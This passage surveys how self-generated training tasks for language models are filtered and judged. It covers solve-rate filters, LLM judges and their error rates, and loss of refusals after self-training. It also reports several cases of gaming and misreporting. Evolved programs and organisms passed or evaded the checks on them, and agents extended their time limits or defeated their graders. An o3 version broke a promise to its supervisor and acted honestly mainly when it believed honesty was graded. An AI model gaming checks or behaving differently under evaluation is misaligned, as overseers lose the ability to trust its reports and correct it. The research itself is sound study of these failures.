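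Mead and colleagues' own score is based on moments when the robot's prospects got worse during an attempt, which suggests that it could have done better. With this score, a method that stores random levels went from very poor results to second place, behind their new generator. But the score relies on the network's predictions, which can be too optimistic in an impossible level, so they set it to zero for any level that the robot has never solved. This brings back the count of successes as a hard constraint, which again excludes solvable levels that are too hard for now.

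### Questions without an answer key

Foster and colleagues applied p(1 − p) to language models that train on existing collections of questions. Their models reached higher final accuracy, and could do so in a third of the training steps. A model that writes its own questions may also lack reliable answers to mark against. Absolute Zero gets its answers by running programs, but most questions cannot be answered that way.

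*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of a language model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. The challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|, where p̂ is the share of answers that match the key, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers match the key. The challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where three to seven of the ten answers match the key.

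Huang and colleagues tested what each part contributes with a model of four billion parameters:

| Version | Average score in mathematics | Average score in general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.57 | 26.34 |
| Full method | 49.07 | 31.15 |
| Without the filter | 47.35 | 26.69 |
| Without the penalty for repetition | 45.76 | 28.73 |

Without the filter, the model kept about three quarters of its gain in mathematics but lost nearly all of its gain in general reasoning. The loss in general reasoning was over 6 points according to the paper's text, but 4.5 according to its table. In mathematics, the penalty for repetition mattered more than the filter.

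The filter measures agreement, which can differ from correctness. Suppose the right answer is 12, and the solver answers 15 six times and 12 four times. Agreement is 60%, so the question passes, and training rewards the wrong answer. If the solver answers 15 all ten times, the filter discards the question as too easy. The lower limit still removes many ambiguous questions, because their answers tend to scatter. *V-Zero* (2026) uses a similar range of 30% to 80% agreement for questions about images, and *Video-Zero* (2026) uses the same range for questions about videos.

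Wrong answer keys became more common as the questions got harder. With GPT-4o as the judge, 79% of R-Zero's keys were right after the first round of training and 63% after the third. With Gemini, the figures were 71% and 49%, so the exact level depends on the judge. *AERO* (2026) found that majority voting gave the right answer for only 35% of questions by the last of five rounds. Some decline is expected when a filter selects questions that the model answers inconsistently, because its majority answer is least reliable on those questions.

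R-Zero's scores eventually fell too. The 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds and then dropped from 49.1 to 46.5 in mathematics. Wrong keys do not fully explain this. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when about 71% of its keys were right, while the larger model was still improving when 49% of its keys were right. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on its own output may also make a model less varied and amplify its biases. *JURY-RL* (2026) warns that rewarding the majority answer can make training collapse, and penalises that answer when a separate verifier cannot confirm it.

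### Tasks with partial credit

SCOPE, built by Kwan and colleagues, extends the approach to tasks with no single right answer, such as planning and summarising. A challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task. A fixed copy of the original model writes three to five yes-or-no criteria from the article. The solver, which has not seen the article, searches for information and writes an answer. The fixed model then scores the answer by the share of criteria it meets. After four attempts, SCOPE discards the task if the mean score is below 0.2 or above 0.8.

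Three rounds of training with SCOPE raised the average score on eight benchmarks for three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The scores rose from 24.4 to 34.8, from 30.7 to 38.5 and from 37.7 to 43.1. Training the same models on about 9,000 curated tasks gave average scores of 33.4, 39.0 and 41.5. Kwan and colleagues did not test SCOPE without the range of 0.2 to 0.8, so how much the range contributed to these gains is unknown.

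In a related test, the challenger's training stopped after the first round, and the strongest model reached only 40.5 instead of 43.1. By the third round, the mean score on the challenger's tasks had risen to 0.71, so tasks can become too easy to be very useful while staying within the accepted range.

A mean score is also less informative when answers can earn partial credit than when they only pass or fail. If each of four answers meets two of four criteria, the mean is 0.5, but the scores do not differ, so they give GRPO no training signal. Kwan and colleagues justify their target of 0.5 with a theorem that the variance of such scores is at most μ(1 − μ), where μ is the mean, but the actual variance can be as low as zero. Rutherford and colleagues suggest measuring the variance of the rewards directly when results are not simply pass or fail.

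### What four attempts can establish

A few attempts give only a rough estimate of the solve rate. With four attempts at a pass-or-fail task, the range of 0.2 to 0.8 accepts any task with one, two or three successes. A task that the model solves 5% of the time has at least one success with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. The table compares this rule with R-Zero's limits of three and seven out of ten, applied here to correct answers:

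| True solve rate | Accepted with 1–3 successes in 4 attempts | Accepted with 3–7 successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 58.9% | 32.2% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 89.1% |

The figures for 99%, 95% and 80% are the same as for 1%, 5% and 20%.

The effect on the training set depends on what the generator produces. Suppose 800 of 1,000 tasks have a 5% solve rate and the other 200 have a 50% solve rate. With four attempts per task, the filter accepts about 148 of the very hard tasks and 175 of the others, so almost half of the accepted tasks are nearly impossible. With ten attempts, it accepts about 9 and 178, but this takes two and a half times as much computation. SCOPE's estimates usually vary less than these, because its scores give partial credit.

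A nearly impossible task that passes the filter mostly wastes computation, since there is a 66% chance that all eight further attempts fail. Marking errors do more harm. An impossible task never passes the filter if the marking is correct, but if the check accepts one wrong answer in 20, the task appears to have a 5% solve rate, and nearly one in five such tasks passes. Every reward the model then earns on those tasks is for a wrong answer.

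False rejects are also common. Filtering with the same four attempts discards 81% of tasks with a true solve rate of 5%, and some of these may be tasks that could teach the model something new. The discarded tasks may not become easier as the model trains on the rest. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that training on some problems can make a model worse at others, especially those it rarely solved to begin with.

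*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to keep some of these tasks. It uses many attempts to find problems near the limit of the model's ability, then adds guidance from a teacher so that some attempts succeed. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) found that replacing single steps in a model's reasoning with a teacher's was often not enough on problems the model had failed all five times, since such attempts may contain several mistakes.

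### What a solve rate leaves out

Even a perfectly measured solve rate does not show why a model sometimes fails. For example, a model asked how many days there are from 3 May to 10 May might answer 7 half the time and 8 the other half, depending on whether it counts both dates. If the answer key says 7, the solve rate is 50% and p(1 − p) is at its maximum, but training only teaches the model to guess which reading the author intended. The solve rate for predicting a fair coin toss also stays at 50% however long the model trains, because the outcome is pure chance.

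A challenger rewarded for the solver's uncertainty can earn that reward with questions that are merely confusing. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) criticises R-Zero's reward on similar grounds, because the reward measures how confused the solver is, not whether the question would teach the solver to use tools. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree, but an ambiguous question could earn that reward too.

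SCOPE provides evidence that the problem occurs in practice. In two additional filters, the fixed model checks that each task names identifiable things and relates to the source article. When Kwan and colleagues removed these filters, the challenger increasingly wrote generic tasks that ignored the article but still produced middling scores. After three rounds of training without the filters, the trained model scored 37.4, slightly below its score before training. With the filters, it scored 43.1.

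Like the criteria in POET and AC/DC, a solve rate does not measure harm. Selection by p(1 − p) can even favour a harmful task, since a task that the model solves in half of its attempts gets the highest score. Kwan and colleagues acknowledge that SCOPE's filters do not screen for harmful content, and that the effects could build up over rounds because the solver trains on whatever passes. They recommend a separate safety filter on the generated tasks.

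## How reliable are language models as screeners of generated tasks?

A task with a solve rate of one half may be good or ambiguous, and finding out which requires reading it. Generators write far more tasks than people have time to read, so developers usually have a language-model judge read them.

*Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pipeline, used to generate realistic tasks for testing whether agents can build their own software tools. A language model reads the description of a set of tools, such as a search engine for holiday homes, and writes tasks that a user might request. A judge then grades each task from 1 to 5 for quality, realism, verifiability (how easily someone can check the answer) and stability (whether the answer stays the same at another time or place). The program keeps a task only if every grade is above 3 and the judge also considers it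 solvable.

With whole-number grades, a task needs at least a 4 on all four criteria, so a task with three 5s and a 3 fails. The rule is a hard constraint, but each grade is a proxy for the quality it is meant to measure.

The judge's full prompt asks for seven ratings, including how hard it is to pick the right tool and whether the request contains all the necessary information, with reasons before each rating. An agent then attempts the surviving tasks, and a judge rates the attempts. Finally, three graduate-level reviewers spent two weeks rechecking the tasks, which left 2,150. The account of this review doesn't include the number of tasks they removed, which would have shown how often the judge was wrong.

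### Fifty accepted and fifty rejected tasks

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Firefly*, measured their judge's mistakes. In their pipeline, a language model first calls real online services and then writes a question that the recorded outputs answer. One question asks which of amazon.com and netflix.com was registered first, and by how many years.

The judge checks that the answer is verifiable, that only one answer is correct, that people can read the outputs, that the task scores at least 5 out of 10 for realism, and that its stated difficulty fits the number and kind of steps. A task that fails any check is removed. Of 9,275 candidates, 5,144 passed.

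For the audit, Lu and colleagues drew 50 accepted and 50 rejected tasks at random and mixed them. Human annotators assessed all 100 without knowing the judge's decisions.

| Annotators' assessment | Accepted tasks | Rejected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions are clear | 84% | 64% |
| Exactly one answer is defensible | 82% | 66% |
| Tool outputs support every part of the recorded answer | 80% | 72% |
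| All three | 78% | 38% |
| Average realism, from 1 to 5 | 4.50 | 4.28 |

If these samples represent the whole pool, about 5,600 of the 9,275 candidates were sound. The judge kept about 4,000 of these, along with about 1,100 of the 3,700 flawed tasks. Filtering therefore raised the share of sound tasks from 60% to 78%, but discarded about 1,600 sound tasks, or 28% of them. With only 50 tasks sampled from each group, the 95% confidence intervals for the share of sound tasks are wide, running from about 65% to 87% for accepted tasks and from 26% to 52% for rejected ones.

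The number of false rejects is probably an overestimate, because the judge also rejected tasks for reasons outside the annotators' three criteria. For example, it could reject a task with a clear question and a correct answer because the task's author had labelled it "hard" when it took one step.

The recorded answers are more worrying. Lu and colleagues describe them as correct by construction because they come from real tool outputs, yet the annotators found that a fifth of the accepted tasks had an answer with an unsupported part. Some of these answers may only repeat something from the question, which is pointless but not false. In others, the model that turned the outputs into a question and an answer presumably made a mistake. The judge was little help here, because a difference between 80% and 72% could easily be chance in samples this small.

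The accepted flawed tasks failed more criteria on average than the rejected ones. The 11 accepted flawed tasks failed 27 criteria in total, or about 2.5 each, while the 31 rejected ones failed 49, or about 1.6 each.

Training on the accepted tasks still raised a four-billion-parameter model's first-attempt success rate on the test tasks from 28.1% to 41.5%, and the model also improved on benchmarks built by other researchers. Lu and colleagues did not train a model on the unfiltered tasks, so the judge's contribution to this gain is unknown.

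The 200 test tasks come from the same filtered pool, so the flaws may have affected the test too. With 16 attempts at each task, the trained model solved 57.0% of them at least once. Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, also solved 57.0%, which casts doubt on Lu and colleagues' suggestion that the rest were too hard for such a small model. If 22% of the test tasks are flawed and unsolvable, they account for about half of the failures.

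Flawed tasks can also become a larger share of the training set as training goes on. The program permanently removes a task once the model solves it in all eight attempts, but keeps tasks the model always fails. Suppose 22% of the 4,944 training tasks are flawed and the program never removes any of them because the model never solves them in all eight attempts. Once the program has removed half of the sound tasks, flawed ones make up 36% of the remaining tasks.

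### What agreement between judges proves

Human audits take time, so some researchers compare two language models instead. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes training data for agents that delegate work to other agents and must decide which tools and files each one may use. The language model GLM-5.2 wrote the tasks, produced 4,413 worked examples, judged them and kept 2,871. To check its judgments, the researchers drew 100 examples at random from the unfiltered set and had GPT-6 Sol judge them too. The two models agreed on 91.

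Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both models accept 65% of examples, as GLM-5.2 did overall, they would agree by chance 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of the time, and κ is about 0.80. Human reviewers in the study by Xia and colleagues reached a κ of 0.85 on that study's material. The two models clearly respond to the same features of an example.

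Because the verdicts are yes or no, exactly one model was wrong in each of the nine disagreements over 100 examples, so the two models cannot both be more than 95.5% accurate. The comparison sets no lower limit on their accuracy, because they could both be wrong on any number of the 91 examples where they agreed, and no person labelled the examples. If an agent grants access to a file that looks relevant but is unnecessary, both models may miss it for the same reason. GLM-5.2 also judged its own work, and a model that makes a certain mistake when writing may well overlook it when reading.

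The agreement shows only that the verdicts depend little on which of the two models gives them, though *From Procedures to Permissions* treats it as support for using the judge as a filter. The trained agents consistently did worse when the researchers replaced the judge's selection with a random one, which is better evidence that the judge was useful.

### What voting can repair

Using several judges and following the majority is a common remedy for unreliable verdicts. How much it helps depends on whether the judges make their mistakes on the same tasks. The table assumes that each judge is wrong on 20% of tasks:

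| Source of the errors | One judge | Majority of three | Majority of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent for each judge | 20% | 10.4% | Almost 0% |
| Half independent, half from a shared blind spot | 20% | 13.1% | 10% |
| All from a shared blind spot | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Asking the same model repeatedly averages out the randomness in its answers but doesn't remove its systematic errors. Models from different developers probably share fewer of these errors, but nobody can tell how many without human labels.

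Majority voting increases the error rate when each judge is wrong more than half the time. If each judge misses a subtle flaw 60% of the time, a majority of three independent judges misses it 65% of the time. R-Zero's answer keys, which also came from a majority vote, became less reliable as its questions got harder.

A stricter rule would accept a task only if two judges approve it. By the estimates above, the Firefly judge passes 72% of sound tasks and 31% of flawed ones. Two independent judges with these rates would together accept about 2,900 sound and 350 flawed tasks. The share of accepted tasks that are sound would rise to 89%, but almost half of all sound tasks would be rejected. If the judges tend to miss the same flaws, more flawed tasks would get through than calculated here.

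All these error rates also may not hold when the generator is optimized to exploit the judge. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, rewarded a generator when a safety classifier made errors, and the generator soon began to produce mislabelled examples.

### Judging interest and success

Some judges assess whether a task is interesting instead of looking for flaws. In OMNI-EPIC (Faldor, Zhang, Cully and Clune, 2024), language models invented tasks for a simulated robot and wrote the code for them. A language model compared each new task with similar earlier ones and rejected it if it was not interesting enough. The generated code also tested whether the robot had succeeded.

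A model's judgement of whether a task is interesting can only be checked against people's opinions, because the question has no correct answer. Whether the task has been completed does have a correct answer, and code checks it consistently, but the model that writes the code can get the condition wrong. For example, the code might count a robot as having crossed a bridge when the robot has only travelled the right distance beside it.

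Later systems have narrowed the first question. The judge in AC/DC checks only whether a task differs enough from earlier ones, while Xia et al. and Lu et al. screen for realism.

To check for success, Xia and colleagues have a judge read the record of an attempt and decide whether the user could now achieve the goal without further help. The prompt tells the judge not to assume that an action happened without evidence in the record, so that an agent cannot pass by announcing what it will do. Lu and colleagues first compare each field of the answer with the recorded one, and use a judge only if the fields do not match exactly.

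To test how much their results depend on that judge, they replaced the model both as judge and in its other role, filling in missing tool responses during training. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured success rate was 4.2 points higher on average over 15 stages of training. With a larger model from the original judge's family, it was about 1 point lower. With all three judges, the trained model improved by a similar amount and peaked at the same stage. A judge can therefore be good enough to compare versions of a model even if the absolute scores are uncertain.

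### Valid programs and harmful ones

Absolute Zero checks the puzzles its model writes by running code rather than using a language model as a judge. For the two kinds of puzzle in which the model writes a new program, Zhao and colleagues check that the program runs without an error, returns something, uses no banned packages, and gives the same output when run twice.

In the third kind of puzzle, the solver must reconstruct an earlier program from examples and a short written message. The model also writes the message, and Zhao and colleagues don't constrain its content.

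Only the ban on packages addresses harm, and it protects the computer that runs the program. The protection is incomplete because the ban does not cover Python's built-in `open` function, which can overwrite a file. The paper also lists this check after the program's first run. If the code follows that order, the check cannot prevent damage in that run.

None of the three checks tests what the model learns. A program that inserts a person's name and bank into a phishing email would pass them all, because rejecting it would require a filter that recognises what the text is for.

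Zhao and colleagues found that the language model Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced disturbing reasoning after training with their method. In one example, its stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need human oversight.

The example is hard to interpret. The training rewards the model for puzzles that its solver usually fails, so a wish to outsmart machines is close to what the reward encourages. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often these passages appeared or whether the model produced any before training. All three checks would miss such passages because they apply only to the program, not to the reasoning that led to it.

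Judges for clarity and realism have the same limitation. None of the seven ratings in *Tool-Genesis* or the five criteria in *Firefly* measures whether a task is harmful. Xia and colleagues exclude tools that require strong isolation from the rest of the computer, but harmless tools can still be used for harmful tasks. For example, a request to find out where a named stranger lives needs only a search engine, and it can be clear, realistic, complete and easy to verify.

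### Safety after training on self-written tasks

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared four models before and after Zhao and colleagues trained them. For HarmBench, HEx-PHI and SALAD-Bench, which are collections of harmful requests, the table gives the percentage of safe responses. For RedCode-Gen, which asks for malicious programs, it gives the percentage of requests that the model refused.

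| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion parameters | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

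All 14 scores fell. Shao and colleagues also repeated the training for 200 steps with two of the models, testing them every ten steps, and safety declined gradually throughout. They report that safety fell even though the self-written training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

These models had little safety training to begin with. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) started with three models that refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. They trained each for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and, separately, with another self-training method. Refusal rates fell to roughly 70% to 75%, mostly in the first 200 steps.

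Neither comparison establishes that self-written tasks weakened safety. Testing that would require training the same models for just as long on harmless tasks written by people. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety, so the cause may be training that rewards a model for completing tasks and never for refusing one.

This explanation fits agents that learn without any change to their parameters. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) studied agents that store records of past tasks and consult them later. Agents became less safe in high-stakes situations even when their records covered only harmless tasks. The paper attributes this to the records showing an agent how to act but never when to refrain. Safety fell further when the records included harmful tasks that the agent had carried out.

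A filter that removed every harmful task would therefore prevent the additional damage from those tasks, but training on harmless ones could still make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Filtering could even remove the only tasks on which refusal was the right answer.

Most of the remedies that researchers have tested change the model. Shao and colleagues gave one model a short round of safety training afterwards, which raised its HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%. When Liu and colleagues added a reward for safe answers during training, safety declined less, but the models also gained less ability.

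The paper's own method looks for the features of a model's internal activity that drive refusals, less than 2% of those examined, and penalises changes to them. Refusals stayed above 95%, and the models improved about as much as without the penalty. But the chosen setting also allowed the model to refuse up to 18% of harmless requests. The paper reports the penalty's weight in that setting inconsistently, as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another.

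### Has anyone tested a filter for harm?

There is very little direct evidence on filters that screen self-written tasks for harm. Kwan and colleagues recommend one for SCOPE but did not build it. Shao and colleagues propose that agents that write their own tools should scan each new tool for weaknesses and have a judge check it again before reuse, but they say they did not test this. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that a solver may reinforce unsafe patterns in its reasoning if nobody supervises the intermediate steps. A filter on tasks would not supervise those steps.

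The closest measurement concerns tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked six language models to turn the resulting 371 samples into tools for an agent. The best model refused only 7.28% of the samples. When instructed to assess safety first, that model refused 69.0%, and another model's refusals rose from 2.70% to 68.5%.

A model that can recognise a danger may thus not report it unless prompted, which is a good reason to ask explicitly about harm in a judge's prompt. Even with such a question, the two models let through nearly a third of the malicious samples, though the test was demanding because another language model had disguised the code. The test included only malicious samples, so it does not show how many harmless projects a model would refuse under the stricter instructions.

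When harmful tasks are rare, most of the tasks a judge rejects can be harmless. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 generated tasks are harmful, and a judge catches 70% of those but also rejects 5% of the harmless ones. It removes 7 harmful tasks and about 500 harmless ones, and leaves 3 harmful tasks in the set. Losing 500 harmless tasks may be acceptable if the generator can easily write more, but they could include many of the tasks on computer security or medicine.

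A direct test of such a filter would be to train three copies of a model on tasks the model wrote itself: one on all the tasks, one on only those that pass the filter, and one on a random selection the same size as the filtered set. Comparing their refusal rates would separate the effect of removing harmful tasks from the effect of training on fewer tasks. None of these studies made that comparison.

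A blind audit like the one for *Firefly* could measure the filter's errors, but it would have to be much larger. If one accepted task in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 50 contains none about 95% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, annotators would have to examine about 3,000 accepted tasks and find no harmful ones.

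## Do constraints hold when the search pushes against them?

Error rates from a blind audit can become outdated if the search then favours whatever the filter lets through. Rewards have a long record of failing under this kind of pressure, and constraints are subject to all but one of the causes.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose programs evolved something unexpected. One researcher, Krcah, bred simulated creatures to jump and scored each by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Evolution typically produced a creature about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that never moved, because a taller tower always scores more under this reward.

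Suppose Krcah had instead set a pass mark of 20 cm for the centre of gravity. A two-metre tower would then have no advantage over a 40 cm one, so nothing would push the creatures to extremes. But a 40 cm tower would still pass without jumping, and would probably be much easier to evolve than a jump. Strengths elsewhere can make up for a penalty but not for missing a pass mark, yet the search still favours the easiest way to pass.

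This is true even if nothing ranks the creatures that pass. If 90% of a tower's mutated offspring pass, because a tower has no moving parts to damage, and 45% of a jumper's do, the ratio of towers to jumpers doubles every generation. After about ten generations, a single tower among 1,000 jumpers has as many descendants as all the jumpers together. The creatures in Chromaria that planted themselves at a fixed compass heading may have spread in a similar way.

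### How a small leak can fill a selection

Suppose a generator produces 1,000,000 candidates and 1% are bad. The filter misses 2% of the bad ones and rejects 10% of the good ones, so it accepts 200 of the 10,000 bad candidates and 891,000 of the 990,000 good ones. About 0.02% of the 891,200 accepted candidates are bad, which looks excellent.

Now suppose the designer uses only the best 0.1% of the accepted candidates, or 891 of them, and the 200 bad ones happen to have the highest scores. About 22% of the selection is then bad. The table also shows what happens if the generator produces ten times as many candidates and the designer still uses 891:

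| Candidates generated | How the designer picks 891 accepted candidates | Bad candidates among the 891 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | At random | 0.2 on average |
| 1,000,000 | Highest scores | 200 (22%) |
| 10,000,000 | At random | 0.2 on average |
| 10,000,000 | Highest scores | 891 (100%) |

The filter has the same error rates in all four rows. With ten times as many candidates, 2,000 bad ones get through, which is more than enough to fill every place.

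The assumption that every bad candidate outscores every good one is extreme. But if only a tenth of the bad candidates did, the bad share of the smaller selection would still be 2.2%, a hundred times the share among all accepted candidates. The flaw that makes a candidate bad often raises its score, as when sealed mazes are scored for difficulty.

### When the condition misses the point

A check can work as designed and still accept a wrong solution. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, was given a program that sorted numbers incorrectly. The tests checked whether the output was in order. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg evolved a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order.

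In another project, researchers using GenProg limited how much processor time a program could use, to stop programs from running indefinitely. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program computes nothing, so these programs stayed within the limit but never finished. Size caps have a milder version of this problem, since code can be short by the chosen measure without being simpler.

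Designers usually respond by adding the missing condition, as they do when a constraint solver's output exposes a gap in its rules. For GenProg, revising the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs. Adding conditions doesn't always work. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model to rule this out. The next search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

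### When selection finds the check's errors

Small errors in a simulation become a problem when a search can exploit them. Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used larger time steps for robots with few cells to save computing time. Evolution reduced the robots to a handful of cells. The time steps became so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the collision, and the force it applied to push them out drove the robots along. The group had to raise the minimum size, increase the damping on contact with the ground and change how the simulator chose its time steps.

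A search can quickly find an error in the simulator. Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the computer's memory to hold, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models evolve programs, to 67 mathematical problems. They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One cause was testing a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere, such as the condition that a function is never negative.

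For example, a program might check that a function is never negative by testing it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function cos²(100πx) − 0.1 equals 0.9 at each of these 101 points, so it passes every test. Halfway between them it equals −0.1, and it is negative on about a fifth of the interval. A function chosen without reference to the test would rarely be negative only between the test points. But if negative values improve the score, optimizing the score can lead a search to such a function.

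### Ofria's organisms

Lehman and colleagues describe a filter that Charles Ofria used to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He was studying how these organisms, small programs that copy themselves, cope with frequent mutations. An organism could run its code faster, and so replicate faster, by performing certain tasks, and Ofria wanted to exclude this effect. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

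Replication rates stayed level at first and then started to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs and to replicate quickly otherwise. Because the filter removed mutants that replicated quickly during the test, it gave an advantage to those that were fast only outside it, which survived and left more offspring.

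Ofria then gave the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time, at random. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then benefit from performing the task in the normal environment.

Repeating the test would have reduced the benefit of this but not stopped it. An organism passes only if it doesn't perform the task during any test, so one that performs it half of the time has about a 0.1% chance of passing ten independent tests (0.5^10). One that performs it 5% of the time still has a 60% chance (0.95^10), though it gains less speed.

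Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent during the run and deleting any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. This measured the quantity he cared about over many generations, so one lucky test result was no longer enough for an organism to survive. The account describes one project and not a controlled experiment, but in that project, making the test resemble normal conditions removed one exploit and left another.

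### When the process can reach its own check

Some candidates can change the check they have to pass. In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the comparison then gave it and all the others perfect scores. Researchers have since reported language-model agents that extended their own time limits or defeated the judge that graded them.

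Even a very reliable check depends on the software around it. Proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a mathematical proof by fixed rules, but they also let users assume some facts without proving them. Proofs about software, for instance, need assumptions about hardware. *TLA-Verus* (2026), which has agents prove properties of programs, therefore adds one check that the agent has not changed the task and another that it has not assumed what it had to prove. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) found a machine-written proof that compiled without errors although part of it was missing.

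*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) describes a search whose main results depend on Lean and on exact arithmetic. Language-model agents reviewed the system by attacking it. They confirmed the mathematics behind its certificates but found two defects elsewhere in the system. A rounding error could give a bound of 10,000 steps where exact arithmetic gives 10,001, although no published bound turned out to be wrong. More seriously, the program that read Lean's report could be exploited, and it had accepted a proof of a false statement. Lean's own rules were sound, but a search that only has to satisfy the program reading the report can get a false proof accepted without breaking those rules.

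### Training the generator on the verdict

In the example with a million candidates, the filter only discards, and the generator keeps producing the same mixture, so the filter's error rates stay the same. If the generator learns from the filter's decisions, those error rates change, because training makes accepted candidates more likely, including ones the filter should have rejected.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) expresses this by splitting the acceptance rate p into two parts:

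p = p_G + p_H

Here p_G is the share of all outputs that are correct and accepted, and p_H is the share that are wrong and accepted. The reward depends only on their sum, the acceptance rate. Suppose p_G starts at 58% and p_H at 2%, and they later reach 70% and 10%. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong has risen from 3% to 12.5%, but the model also gives more correct outputs than before. If p_G then falls to 55% and p_H rises to 35%, the model gives fewer correct outputs. Only this second change counts as reward hacking in the paper's sense, although the acceptance rate rises both times, from 60% to 80% and then to 90%.

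A rare exploit can take a long time to spread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a formula for how fast a behaviour grows under GRPO, the training method that compares several attempts at the same task. Let π be the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and g the advantage that these attempts have over the others in normalised reward. The log-odds L = ln(π/(1 − π)) then change at the rate:

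dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

The constant κη depends on the training set-up. For an exploit that appears in one attempt out of 1,000, π(1 − π) is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for one that appears in half of the attempts, so its log-odds grow 250 times more slowly. If the formula holds, an exploit that starts in one attempt out of 10,000 takes roughly ten times as long to become common as one that starts in one out of 1,000. The same filter can therefore seem safe throughout a short training run and fail in a longer one.

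Training can also spread traits that the filter does not test. In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trait that had no effect on the reward became more common during training when it was positively correlated with rewarded actions, and less common when the correlation was negative. A trait that none of the available actions showed could not spread.

### Evidence that models learn to please the grader

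When a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers behaves the same as one that follows the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what models believe about their grader. The researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the roles reversed. The difference in behaviour between the two copies shows how far the model follows the grader.

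The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, but can complete its programming task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often the model broke its promise:

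| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any of the documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewards completion. It was more honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. A test of honesty would therefore give a misleadingly good result if the model thought honesty was being graded.

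The effect also appeared in a second honesty test, about falsifying reports. In 14 tests of harmless choices of programming style, the pull towards the grader grew on average, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found none sufficient. However, they studied a single training run and had no parallel run with better graders, so they could not isolate the cause of the change.

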